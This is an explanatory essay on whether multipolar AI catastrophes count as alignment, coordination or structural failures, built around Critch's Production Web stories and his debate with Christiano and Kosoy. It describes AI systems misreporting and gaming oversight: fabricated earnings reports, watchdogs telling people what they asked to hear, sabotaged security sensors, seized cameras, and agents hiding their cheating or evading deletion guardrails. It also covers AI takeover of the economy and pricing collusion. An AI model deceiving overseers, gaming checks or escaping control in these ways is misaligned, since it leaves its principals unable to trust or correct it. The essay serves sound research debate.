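# Are multipolar AI catastrophes alignment failures, coordination failures or structural risks?

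## Catastrophes that no single AI causes

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly concerned a single powerful system that pursues the wrong goal and escapes human control. Critch and Russell (2023) noted this focus in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, and pointed out that interactions among many systems could also endanger humanity. In such a catastrophe, companies, governments and AI systems each do something that makes sense given their own situation, but their combined actions ruin human prospects.

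Humanity could lose control even if everyone's AI serves its owner tolerably well, and researchers disagree about what kind of failure that would be. Some call it an alignment failure, because the AI systems ended up doing what people did not want. Others call it a coordination failure among the people and institutions that deployed the systems, or a structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relations among all the parties. The label matters because it tends to affect who sees prevention as their job.

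### The basic terms

Writers on the future of AI sort scenarios by how many centres of power they contain. In a unipolar scenario, one state, company or AI system gains enough of a lead to override everyone else. In a multipolar scenario, several actors or AI systems have significant power and none controls the rest. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Multipolar Scenarios*, which refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines them more briefly as scenarios in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) calls a world unipolar only if one actor could behave with impunity even if everyone else united against it. By that standard human civilization has always been multipolar, even in the years after the Cold War, when other states and corporations could still check the United States. A multipolar catastrophe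 could therefore start from an ordinary distribution of power.

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts, such as a user, a company's board or a defence ministry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a deliberately narrow definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI is aligned with its operator, his term for the principal, if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this intent alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples without realising that their employer prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken. An aligned system can therefore contribute to a disaster, for example by overlooking a harmful side effect or by building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

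Single-single alignment is alignment of one AI system with one principal. The term follows Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which distinguishes single/single delegation, where one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system, from multi/multi delegation, where many stakeholders rely on many systems. A company or ministry can count as one stakeholder if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. They doubt that single/single delegation would last, because outsiders will want a share of control over any powerful system and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories have reason to reproduce its capabilities. Solving single-single alignment would therefore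 probably lead to a world with many aligned systems working for principals who want different things.

Scheming is a more specific fault. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes it as pretending to be aligned while secretly following another agenda. Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on those tests, describes it as "covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals". The behaviour must be both covert and misaligned. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, classes misalignment without concealment as only "scheming-related". It applies the full term to cases such as coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Scheming always involves one system deceiving the people who oversee it, so a disaster in which every AI system reported honestly to its principal would involve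 no scheming.

### The Production Web

Much of the debate is about the Production Web, a story by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) set out to describe how AI could lead to human extinction without any single human or machine being the cause. He told the story in four versions.

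In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms turn it into "management assistants". The software reads a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon discover that it can run their staff without them. Variants spread through nearly every industry and replace managers, sometimes including chief executives. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind, and others see this and automate further.

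Mostly automated companies close deals faster than other companies, so they form a small economy by trading with each other. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Eventually the group needs no input from outside companies, and within a few years most of its members have retired all their human workers on generous terms.

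Oversight weakens less visibly. Each company seems to be maximizing production in its sector, but its true objective is encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters trained during the early software boom. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer no remedy, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers have plenty of goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the companies' well-defended facilities for their basic needs, and the companies no longer need to appease anyone. Humans then run out of arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which the machines do not need.

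In Version 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers and chief technology officers lose their jobs before managers do, and a "manager-assistant" comes later. In Version 1c, human institutions do better. Some banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business, and regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow or lose significance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find no way to do this short of civil war. In all three versions, automation rises, human control shrinks and the same resources run out. To Critch, it matters only that banks and governments eventually fall behind, not how or when.

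The three versions are not independent evidence for their shared ending, because Critch wrote it into each of them. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to picture do so because the market forces behind them seem realistic. The ending depends heavily on those forces, but large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist automation. Each such delay would give governments time that they don't have in the story. Critch also says little about what any individual AI system decides along the way, so researchers can still dispute whether the systems in the story are misaligned.

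Critch and Russell retold the story in 2023 and broke its mechanism into four steps. AI spread while it was helping its users. Control then passed gradually to AI systems, because companies needed internal automation to work quickly and preferred to trade with partners who had also automated. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down. Once the loop of production and consumption had closed, the companies had no business reason to protect human well-being. An industry built by humans may not go on serving them, and Critch and Russell give the example of the fossil fuel industry, which is now very hard to regulate or shut down. In their retelling, people depend so heavily on the web of companies that even the best remaining outcome, an orderly shutdown, brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

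### The fast versions

Version 1d follows the same course in little more than a year. A fictional company releases open-source bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to launch decentralized autonomous organizations, which are software-run bodies that make deals through self-executing contracts. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they do business with almost every major company, and they later win the public over with free houses and favourable coverage on news sites that they run anonymously. Three of them then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and the story ends as version 1a does. Version 1d is a less pure example than the slower versions because the organizations succeed partly by concealing that they run the news sites.

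In the Flash War, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Critch describes two variants, one in which each system automatically retaliates with everything the country has, and another in which human officers read the system's output under public instructions to retaliate in the same way. In both, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. Involving humans doesn't change the outcome, because each side still answers a major threat with a major threat. Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make such a war less likely. But he says the standoff is as essential to the result as the malfunction, so calling the war an accident is accurate but incomplete.

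The "flash crash" of 2010 is a mild real precedent for the stories. According to Critch and Russell, trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Humans stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, but in the stories they have no chance to do so.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch calls what these versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning a process that tends to the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away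 from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. Critch thinks some processes that lead to extinction may work the same way, so that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the structure in which all the companies operate.

A process that recovers from disturbances probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In the Production Web, the loop is competition. Faster producers grow, slower ones disappear, and humans are slow. The loop works the same way whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or lose their customers to something quicker. Someone who has identified the loop can therefore predict, without knowing the sequence, that machines will replace people, and can try to intervene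 on the loop. Critch's nearer-term example is a race to the bottom on safety among AI companies, in which any company that maintains its standards falls behind, though he notes that races to the top have also happened. He does not treat these processes as agents or think they are all bad. For instance, he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among solutions to AI regulation as a RAAP that would protect society.

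In the restaurant example, the group keeps walking if one member is distracted, but not if everyone decides to eat at home. Similarly, competition can defeat a single cautious company but still give way to a binding agreement among all companies. Version 1c rules out such an agreement by assuming that countries with loose rules outgrow those with strict ones.

Critch then offers two causal descriptions of the Production Web's ending. The agent-focused description is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic description is that pressure to increase production set off processes that gradually excluded humans from control of the world and finally from existence. He considers the two compatible, like chemical and biological accounts of the human body. The first suggests trying to give every agent strong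 preferences against the marginalization and extinction of humans, while the second suggests trying to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch calls both kinds of work valuable and "arguably necessary", but concedes that it is still unclear how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

He is right that the descriptions are compatible, but a researcher who spends a year on the preferences of AI systems can't spend that year on the rules of competition. Critch himself worried that the researchers who thought technically about extinction risk were almost entirely different people from those who thought technically about agent-agnostic processes.

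### What a label may have to do

People disagree over labels partly because they use the same label to name a cause, assign blame or choose a remedy. Different labels may fit these purposes, even within a single case.

A cause of a catastrophe is something without which it would not have happened, and there are usually several candidates. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a businessman, Bob, who can rescue his struggling company with an AI that plans its strategy. Bob suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually use all the resources of the universe to keep businesses like his nominally successful. This looks like misalignment because the AI's values prevail, like misuse because Bob knowingly chose the path, and like an accident because lawmakers may simply have erred in leaving the choice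 to him. Grace concludes that the outcome needed both Bob's choice and the AI's values, so it makes little sense to trace it to one party's values. Similarly, Critch and Krueger leave open whether system A "brought about" the result if it builds system B and B makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Blame requires someone who is accountable for what happened. Critch and Russell built their taxonomy around accountability, and its first category, "diffusion of responsibility", covers technology for which no unified group is primarily accountable, including the Production Web. The question of who should deal with a future risk has clearer answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the typical respondent held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks, and rated governance bodies similarly. The typical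 responsibility rating for the people most exposed to the harms was only minimal to moderate. One explanation in the study is that these people have too little leverage to reduce the risks, which concerns their ability to act rather than who caused the harm.

The choice of remedy depends on what would work, which may not be fixing the main cause. Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. Sorting disasters by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would cover every case but do neither. They cite lead in food as a precedent. Tiny amounts can add up to mental health problems that no consumer could trace to a particular meal, and the remedy that works is a regulator that tests food and makes shops keep legible records. In the Flash War, likewise, engineers might fix the detector long before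 diplomats resolved the distrust between the two governments, even if a historian would call the distrust the main cause.

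## When a catastrophe counts as an alignment failure

In the Production Web scenario, AI systems run nearly every company, and humanity dies out although nobody wanted it to. Some readers conclude that the systems must have been misaligned, while others blame ruinous competition between systems that followed their instructions. They cannot settle this without agreeing on what makes a system misaligned. Researchers have used at least three criteria: the outcome, whether the system met a target set beforehand, and whether the cause of the harm lay inside the system.

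### Judging by the outcome

Under the outcome test, a catastrophe that nobody wanted means that some AI system was misaligned, so the Production Web is an alignment failure. But the test does not identify which system was misaligned, and the Production Web would still count as an alignment failure if every company's software had done exactly what its board asked. As Christiano pointed out, the test also makes aligned AI safe by definition. He dislikes defining alignment as building systems that produce good outcomes, but he thinks intent alignment would prevent the Production Web.

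The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann makes the fullest case against the outcome test in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). Großmann starts from the fact that nobody can observe an intention directly. The word "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. Unless someone specifies which of these counts before the system acts, critics can later call almost any harm unintended. Misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation that no evidence could refute. Harm is also an unreliable sign of misalignment, because an aligned system may cause it by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

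His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system might reasonably count as aligned given the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned under the outcome test, even though nothing about it had changed. The test also doesn't specify how many years to wait before judging.

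Critch made a similar demand in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had written that the systems in his stories were misaligned. He asked whether she was inferring this from the bad ending or from particular decisions, and invited her to name one decision that showed misalignment.

### Setting the target first

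Großmann proposes judging a system against a target set in advance. He compares this to negligence law, where liability depends on what a person could have known when they acted. Some working definitions already follow this approach. Großmann says that OpenAI and the evaluation organization METR class unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

Under this test, whether the Production Web's software counts as aligned depends on who writes the target and how broadly. The companies buy management software to make more profitable decisions, and it does. Judged by that instruction alone, the software could count as aligned until the end. But if shareholders had written down at the start why they wanted profits, the target would have included receiving the money and being alive to spend it, and the software achieves neither. Großmann's rule therefore stops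 critics from making up a target after the fact, but it doesn't establish that the systems in the story are aligned.

A fair judge applying the standard of negligence law might blame the later systems but not the early ones. The first management assistants could hardly have foreseen that their spread would end in famine. But once farmland and drinking water were running out, systems capable of running an economy would almost certainly have foreseen it.

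Großmann doubts that anyone could write a fully satisfactory target. People disagree about what it should contain, and even an agreed target may depend on facts that nobody yet knows. For instance, an AI system might help a drug company improve a protein interaction that seems harmless until a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related one. AI may also change the values by which people judge it, which he calls "performative target shift". A board that has lived with automation for ten years might approve decisions it would have rejected at the start. He objects that aligning AI with principles chosen by a fair process would require people to agree on what makes a process fair. These problems are serious for a system that moderates speech or advises on medical care. They matter less for extinction, since almost any target a board might write would rule it out.

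### Looking for a cause inside the system

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 definition, a system is misaligned when it causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. Harm caused by bad luck in the outside world does not count as misalignment.

Critch's story contains evidence for both an internal and an external cause. Developers tuned the companies' opaque software for productive business practices, and nothing in the story suggests that they gave any weight to human survival. This looks like an internal cause. But people give those networks so much power because of competition between companies, which is external to all the systems. Applying the definition properly requires knowing why a particular system bought the last farmland or used up the water, and Critch doesn't describe any such decision. The definition also refers to the designers,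 who in this story are not the people relying on the system, so software could do everything its developer endorsed and still ruin the company that bought it.

### The objection about shareholders

Kosoy and Christiano thought the story contained enough evidence to judge whether the catastrophe was an alignment failure. Kosoy argued that the management assistants fail their own users and owners, which is misalignment in the ordinary, single-AI sense. She could imagine different kinds of catastrophe, in which AI systems that faithfully serve different users interact in a way that leaves all the users worse off, or an aligned system has to compete with unaligned ones that other people have already deployed. But she did not think either problem drove Critch's stories.

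Christiano developed the objection by asking what an aligned company would do in the same market. Competition would require it to automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as they do. But competition explains only why companies produce and reinvest so much, not who benefits from the proceeds. An aligned company would use its wealth for its shareholders, and if food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. The companies in the story let their shareholders die, so they are not aligned with their shareholders. Christiano added that an aligned chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading, whereas the directors in Critch's story remain uninformed.

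Competition could still be to blame if a company had to neglect its shareholders in order to survive. Christiano thought looking after them cost too little to threaten a company's survival. He imagined an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and one owner who reinvests only 95%. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about 31%, which strengthens his argument. The estimate assumes that all owners earn the same return and that nobody takes anyone else's property by force. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he expected companies or cultures that cared only about power to overtake the others quickly, early in the transition to advanced AI.

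Another participant questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even today. Companies generally try to raise their share value, which they can do while harming the society their shareholders live in. Someone who owns shares in two rival companies also loses when one destroys the other. Software that maximized share value could therefore achieve a company's usual goal and still hurt its owners. This makes the "ordinary sense" of alignment less clear than Kosoy and Christiano suggested, because the principal could be the company or its owners. The objection does not answer their criticism of the later part of the story, in which the companies' activities benefit fewer and fewer people, shareholders or otherwise.

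### The automated chief executive

Critch answered with a more detailed account of one company. Its chief executive is an AI system that at first meets the board regularly for what he called "alignment check-ins", in which directors correct its course. The directors then notice that these meetings are making the company slow and uncompetitive, so they tell the system to act without them. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the other boards to stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

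In this version, humans start the loss of control by giving an instruction, and the system honestly warns them before it obeys. Critch called the automated chief executive highly aligned, though not perfectly so, because it kept the board "locally happy" with its decisions given the competition it faced. He thought the whole company became less aligned with human values because the board failed to agree with other boards.

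Christiano replied that such a system was misaligned, and that pleasing people with each decision while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment. He would expect the same behaviour if companies deployed existing machine learning systems in that role without any progress on alignment. He argued that a system that takes someone's property and won't return it on request is misaligned, even if daily supervision could have prevented the theft. He said the same of a system that behaves well only when people can check, while understanding that its other actions will lead to their deaths. He agreed with Critch that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

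*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes something similar in existing systems. It reports that AI systems seem to be improving faster at producing work that looks useful than at producing work that is useful, especially on tasks that are hard to check. Users feel they are making good progress and later discover they were not. The systems often fail to mention their own cheating, even to a user who would obviously want to know. This is an impression from working with the systems, and poor work is far less serious than lethal decisions. But the pattern makes it more plausible that an automated chief executive could keep a board satisfied for years without serving it well.

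The disagreement depends partly on what the check-ins are for. They might supply information the system lacks, in which case a system without them would make more mistakes but would still be aligned in Christiano's sense. Or they might restrain a system that already knows what the board wants and would otherwise do something else. In that case the system was misaligned from the start, and the meetings only hid it. Critch's account of the warning fits a system that lacks information, but the ending does not, because any chief executive would know without a meeting that the directors want to stay alive.

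Another participant suggested that Christiano and Critch were imagining check-ins that took very different amounts of work. A system that a small team could correct in a couple of days seems only slightly misaligned, but Christiano's description seems more accurate if the correction took a large fraction of the human effort that went into training the system. On this reading, Christiano expects check-ins to become much harder as systems grow more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

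Christiano has shown that the ending of Critch's story, as written, requires AI systems that keep harming their own principals when they could easily know better, so Critch has not described a series of decisions by well-aligned systems that ends in extinction. But Critch has shown how sensible directors could knowingly trade some alignment for speed, which means competition is part of the reason the story contains misaligned systems. Christiano's objection does not refute that explanation.

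### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to use the word for a quantity that can be higher or lower, or for the process of raising it, because alignment research is likely to improve systems without making them perfect. He also considered it dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. The number 1 raised to the power of a million is still 1. But 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or roughly 4 chances in 10⁴⁴. (The natural logarithm of 0.9999 is almost exactly −0.0001, so a million such factors multiply to about e⁻¹⁰⁰.)

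Critch did not say what the 0.9999 measures. The result can be read as humanity's chance of survival only if a system faces a million independent occasions, has a 99.99% chance of acting well on each, and a single failure is fatal. Over a million occasions, 100 failures would be expected on average, so survival would be extremely unlikely.

The answer changes greatly under milder assumptions. If only one failure in a thousand is fatal, the chance of surviving all million occasions is about 90%. Failures are also unlikely to be independent where many companies run copies of the same software. If the copies all succeed or all fail together, the chance of survival is 99.99%, but a failure would happen everywhere at once. Critch's calculation illustrates how small faults can add up, but it does not estimate the actual risk. Großmann also argues that rare failures add up in systems deployed on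 a large scale.

The multiplication fits the automated chief executive better if 0.9999 is the fraction of the board's aims that survives each round of decisions. Directors can restore what has been lost while they hold regular check-ins, but the losses compound once the check-ins stop.

Critch accepted that describing systems as either aligned or not would make sense if those above some level of alignment tended to move towards perfect alignment by themselves. He doubted that this would happen over a wide range of alignment levels, or that anyone could define the range without considering how the people affected were bargaining with each other.

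Christiano didn't object to speaking of degrees of alignment, though he thought the reality was messier than a single number. But he said that the systems in the story know of other actions that would be much better for their principals and don't care. Such systems would score very low on Critch's scale too. Whether alignment is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree therefore doesn't decide whether the Production Web is an alignment failure.

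Critch expected companies to work hard on single-single alignment because they want AI systems that do as they are told. Christiano asked why, in that case, the shareholders in the story fare so badly. Critch replied that companies deploy a system once its reliability passes a threshold. He expected them to set that threshold where the system maintains or improves their competitive position, which is lower than the reliability many such systems would need to run an economy together safely. Each board could then accept a small loss of alignment while wishing that the others wouldn't. This explains the early part of the story better than the end, when shareholders receive nothing and no board could think that its system was working to its advantage.

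### Aligned parts and a misaligned whole

Critch, when pressed to use the language of alignment, wrote that "the production web overall is misaligned with human culture". He said that each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running, and added that people set this bar too low.

Großmann says that alignment does not compose, meaning that aligned systems can form a harmful collective. Suppose that every fishing boat on a lake has an AI captain that does exactly what its owner wants, and every owner wants a bigger catch. Together, the captains could empty the lake of fish while each obeys its owner. Kosoy had earlier allowed for such cases when she described AI systems that serve different users and leave them all worse off. Großmann adds that even an aligned collective may do harm once it interacts with human institutions and changing incentives.

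The Production Web is a weaker example than the lake. People may let a system keep running because it serves them, because they can't tell what it is doing, or because they depend on it. Critch's story contains all three situations, but only a system that serves people is aligned in Christiano's sense. Critch's remark shows that parts which satisfy their users can form a destructive whole, but not that parts trying to do what their users want would do so in this case.

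The meaning of "misaligned" is also unclear when the word is applied to the whole web. The web has no principal, and no one has given it a target. Critch declines to treat such processes as agents, so on his view the web can't be trying to do anything either. Christiano noted that if the companies' interaction had produced a new goal, separate from any one company's, Critch had not said what it was. Calling the web "misaligned" mainly means that its effects are terrible for people, which applies the outcome test to an economy.

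Later in the discussion, Critch gave an example in which the AI systems are better aligned. Two rival cultures, A and B, both have transformative AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture arises that cares more about efficiency and power. Its automated companies make A more productive, and by the time A threatens B, A's leaders can no longer restrain the subculture. To keep up, B allows a similar subculture to grow. Critch specified that the AI systems are aligned with the members of the subculture, and that these people are misaligned with humanity's continued existence, until they too lose control.

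For most of its course, this example depends on power-seeking people winning rather than on any fault in the machines, unlike the Production Web. Christiano asked why they would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but also invest to gain influence. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the power-seeking subculture's methods or invest in its companies. Christiano agreed that this would give the subculture an advantage once it was ahead, but still saw no reason it would get ahead in the first place.

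### A similar plot under the other label

Critch published the Production Web on 31 March 2021. In April, Christiano (2021) published *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*, which he had written some months earlier and considered similar in many ways. Machine learning systems take over factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, many AI systems compete, and humans gradually lose control of an economy that still appears to be going well. In an outer alignment failure, a system correctly learns the goal that developers train it to pursue, but that goal is a poor match for what people want. In Christiano's story, the systems learn to bring about results that humans will approve of in hindsight.

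Early in the story, an AI system runs a Ponzi scheme and an automated factory fabricates its earnings reports. Both can foresee that customers will be unhappy when they find out several months later. People respond by deploying systems that avoid human disapproval over longer periods, which gives the systems a reason to make deceptions last longer. AI watchdogs frighten or reassure people, depending on what those people asked to hear. Other machines deliberately build weaknesses into security sensors, and a defence system lets invaders take a city as long as they help maintain the appearance of safety. Eventually machines seize the cameras and data centres so that the records keep showing good news.

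Critch asked which machines in Christiano's story were misaligned, and Christiano answered that all of them were. Each takes actions that it could easily tell its operators don't want. None of them tries to help people and fails because of the way it interacts with the others. The systems in Critch's Production Web can be tested the same way, by looking at particular decisions and what the system could know when it made them. Christiano describes his machines' decisions, so it is clear that they fail the test, but Critch leaves readers to infer whether his systems would.

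The stories also differ in how much human supervision can achieve. In the Production Web, competition leads people to supervise less, so an agreement to slow down might save them. In Christiano's story, people invest in sensors, audits and watchdogs, and the systems learn to satisfy the checks. More time for oversight would help less there, unless people used it to build systems with different aims. Christiano said on AXRP later that year that social arrangements could in principle thwart machines that did most of society's work but had aims that conflicted with people's. But he thought this would be a very bad position to be in, and that the machines, which would greatly outnumber humans, would probably achieve their aims. People would also find it hard to take the work back if nothing else could do it as efficiently.

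Christiano did not claim that his plot was likely. He expected a somewhat easier alignment problem, a less competent society and a better outcome than the story describes. He also did not treat misaligned machines as the only cause. When Critch asked how the machines had come to be misaligned, Christiano said that people had deployed them because they were useful and no equally useful aligned method was available. People could have escaped by discovering such a method, by foreseeing the outcome and making deals to avoid it, by putting wiser decision-makers in charge of more institutions, or by having a sufficiently competent world government. He said a reader could pick out the lack of any of these as a cause. One reviewer of both stories thought each needed a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people had largely fixed either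 one.

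## When a catastrophe counts as a coordination failure

In Critch's story of the automated chief executive, every board wants all companies to keep supervising their AI systems, but each stops supervising its own. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that all the parties like less than another they could have reached by acting together. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

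Many disasters don't fit this definition, because it requires an available alternative that every party preferred. The Flash War seems to fit, since both countries would rather survive than retaliate and could have agreed to wait for confirmation before firing. But Bob, the businessman in Grace's example, knowingly chooses a future that keeps his company going. If he prefers that to a glorious human future in which his business does worse, he has not failed to coordinate with anyone. The people who lose out live later and could not take part in the decision.

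Availability is harder to judge. Suppose neither country in the Flash War could check whether the other had switched off its automatic retaliation. Each might refuse to switch off its own, and a historian could reasonably say that a treaty was never a real option. Whether a catastrophe counts as a coordination failure therefore depends partly on what the parties could have monitored and enforced.

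### How parties miss a better outcome

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by making the selfish choice whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if nobody made it than if everyone did. The boat owners on Großmann's lake are in this position. An owner who catches less bears the whole loss and gets only a small part of the benefit. A promise to catch less doesn't help much, because anyone who makes it still gains by breaking it.

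Other groups fail even though nobody is tempted to cheat. Drivers are equally safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but they crash if they follow different rules. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, demonstrated this with two language models. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the test illustrates how such failures happen but doesn't measure how often to expect them. A shared convention is an easy solution, because a driver who knows that everyone else keeps right has no reason to keep left.

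Bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Suppose one company would gain 8 if its rival slowed down. Slowing down would cost the rival either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and only the rival knows which. An offer of 6 would always succeed and leave the company with a gain of 2. An offer of 2 would succeed only half the time but leave a gain of 6, so it is worth 3 on average. The company therefore makes the low offer, and half the time there is no deal, although any price between 6 and 8 would have left both sides better off. A cleverer company would make the same offer. Hammond and colleagues argue that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them.

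One case can involve more than one of these problems. The boards in Critch's story face a prisoner's dilemma if they have no agreement, but that doesn't explain why they have none. Critch told Christiano that he had meant the stories to be about failed bargaining and should have written "bargaining failure" or "bargaining non-starter" in more places. He also mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A regulator might see a pact to automate more slowly as a cartel, so the boards could fail to reach a deal because nobody dares to propose one.

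### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together, as the driving models did. Having the same goal means wanting exactly the same outcomes, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Two runners who both want first prize have different goals, because each wants a different person to win. Humans rarely share goals this fully, but a company can easily give many AI agents the same goal. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must act in a split second or communication is impractical.

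They use "conflict" unusually broadly, to mean any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose goals only partly overlap. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing and countries weakening their laws to compete with each other. The boards' loss of control is a conflict in this sense even if the directors get along. Unlike miscoordination, conflict may get worse as AI systems become more capable, because each side can use the extra capability against the others.

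Collusion is unwanted cooperation, in which agents coordinate successfully in ways that harm others. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition, and they consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. The owners need not have asked for collusion, since a learning algorithm can learn by itself that high prices are profitable if competitors also keep theirs high.

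The higher prices hurt drivers but were not a coordination failure, because the station owners earned more and had no reason to want the old prices back. Counting drivers as parties doesn't change this unless they could pay the owners enough to accept lower prices. People who call every harmful result of interacting AI systems a coordination failure therefore overlook cases where the systems caused harm by coordinating successfully.

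The Production Web may be partly such a case. In his discussion with Christiano, Critch said that the production-maximizing parts of rival societies end up cooperating so well that they overwhelm the societies that host them. He cited a suggestion by Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, that groups with uniform values may outcompete groups with mixed values because uniform groups coordinate more easily. Christiano asked why firms would behave like this. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that sold them, and that selling them would also benefit the United States. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained.

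But a deal like that is ordinary trade, and companies that cared about their shareholders would make it too. Critch's argument works only if the indifferent companies are better at finding such deals. He thought they would be, because competition selects for the parts of a company that bargain quickly and have simple aims, and these parts care less about human survival. He gave no example of a bargain that only indifferent companies could reach. If he is right, the catastrophe involves something close to collusion among machines as well as a coordination failure among humans.

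### A game between two boards

A game between two firms shows how competition can hurt both boards even when their advisers serve them perfectly. Each firm decides whether its directors keep checking in with its automated chief executive. The numbers represent everything a board cares about, including profit and safety.

| | Firm B keeps check-ins | Firm B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps check-ins** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
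| **Firm A drops check-ins** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its check-ins, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its check-ins, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. Dropping is better for A in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both firms therefore drop their check-ins and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept them.

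Suppose that A's board consults an AI adviser that shares the board's goals exactly and makes no mistakes. It will recommend dropping the check-ins, because this gains the board 1 whatever B does. The adviser could add that a binding agreement would be better for both firms, and it might be able to negotiate one, but without an agreement it would still recommend dropping the check-ins. B's adviser gives the same advice for the same reason. Both advisers are fully aligned with their boards, yet their advice leaves both boards worse off than a binding agreement would.

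The payoffs in the table still depend on alignment. The boards lose by dropping check-ins because the systems that run their companies do a worse job when unsupervised. If those systems served the boards just as well without check-ins, dropping them would save time without making the systems do a worse job, and there would be no dilemma. The game therefore supports both Critch's view that competition can make boards accept less alignment than they would like and Christiano's view that better alignment methods would make the competition much less dangerous.

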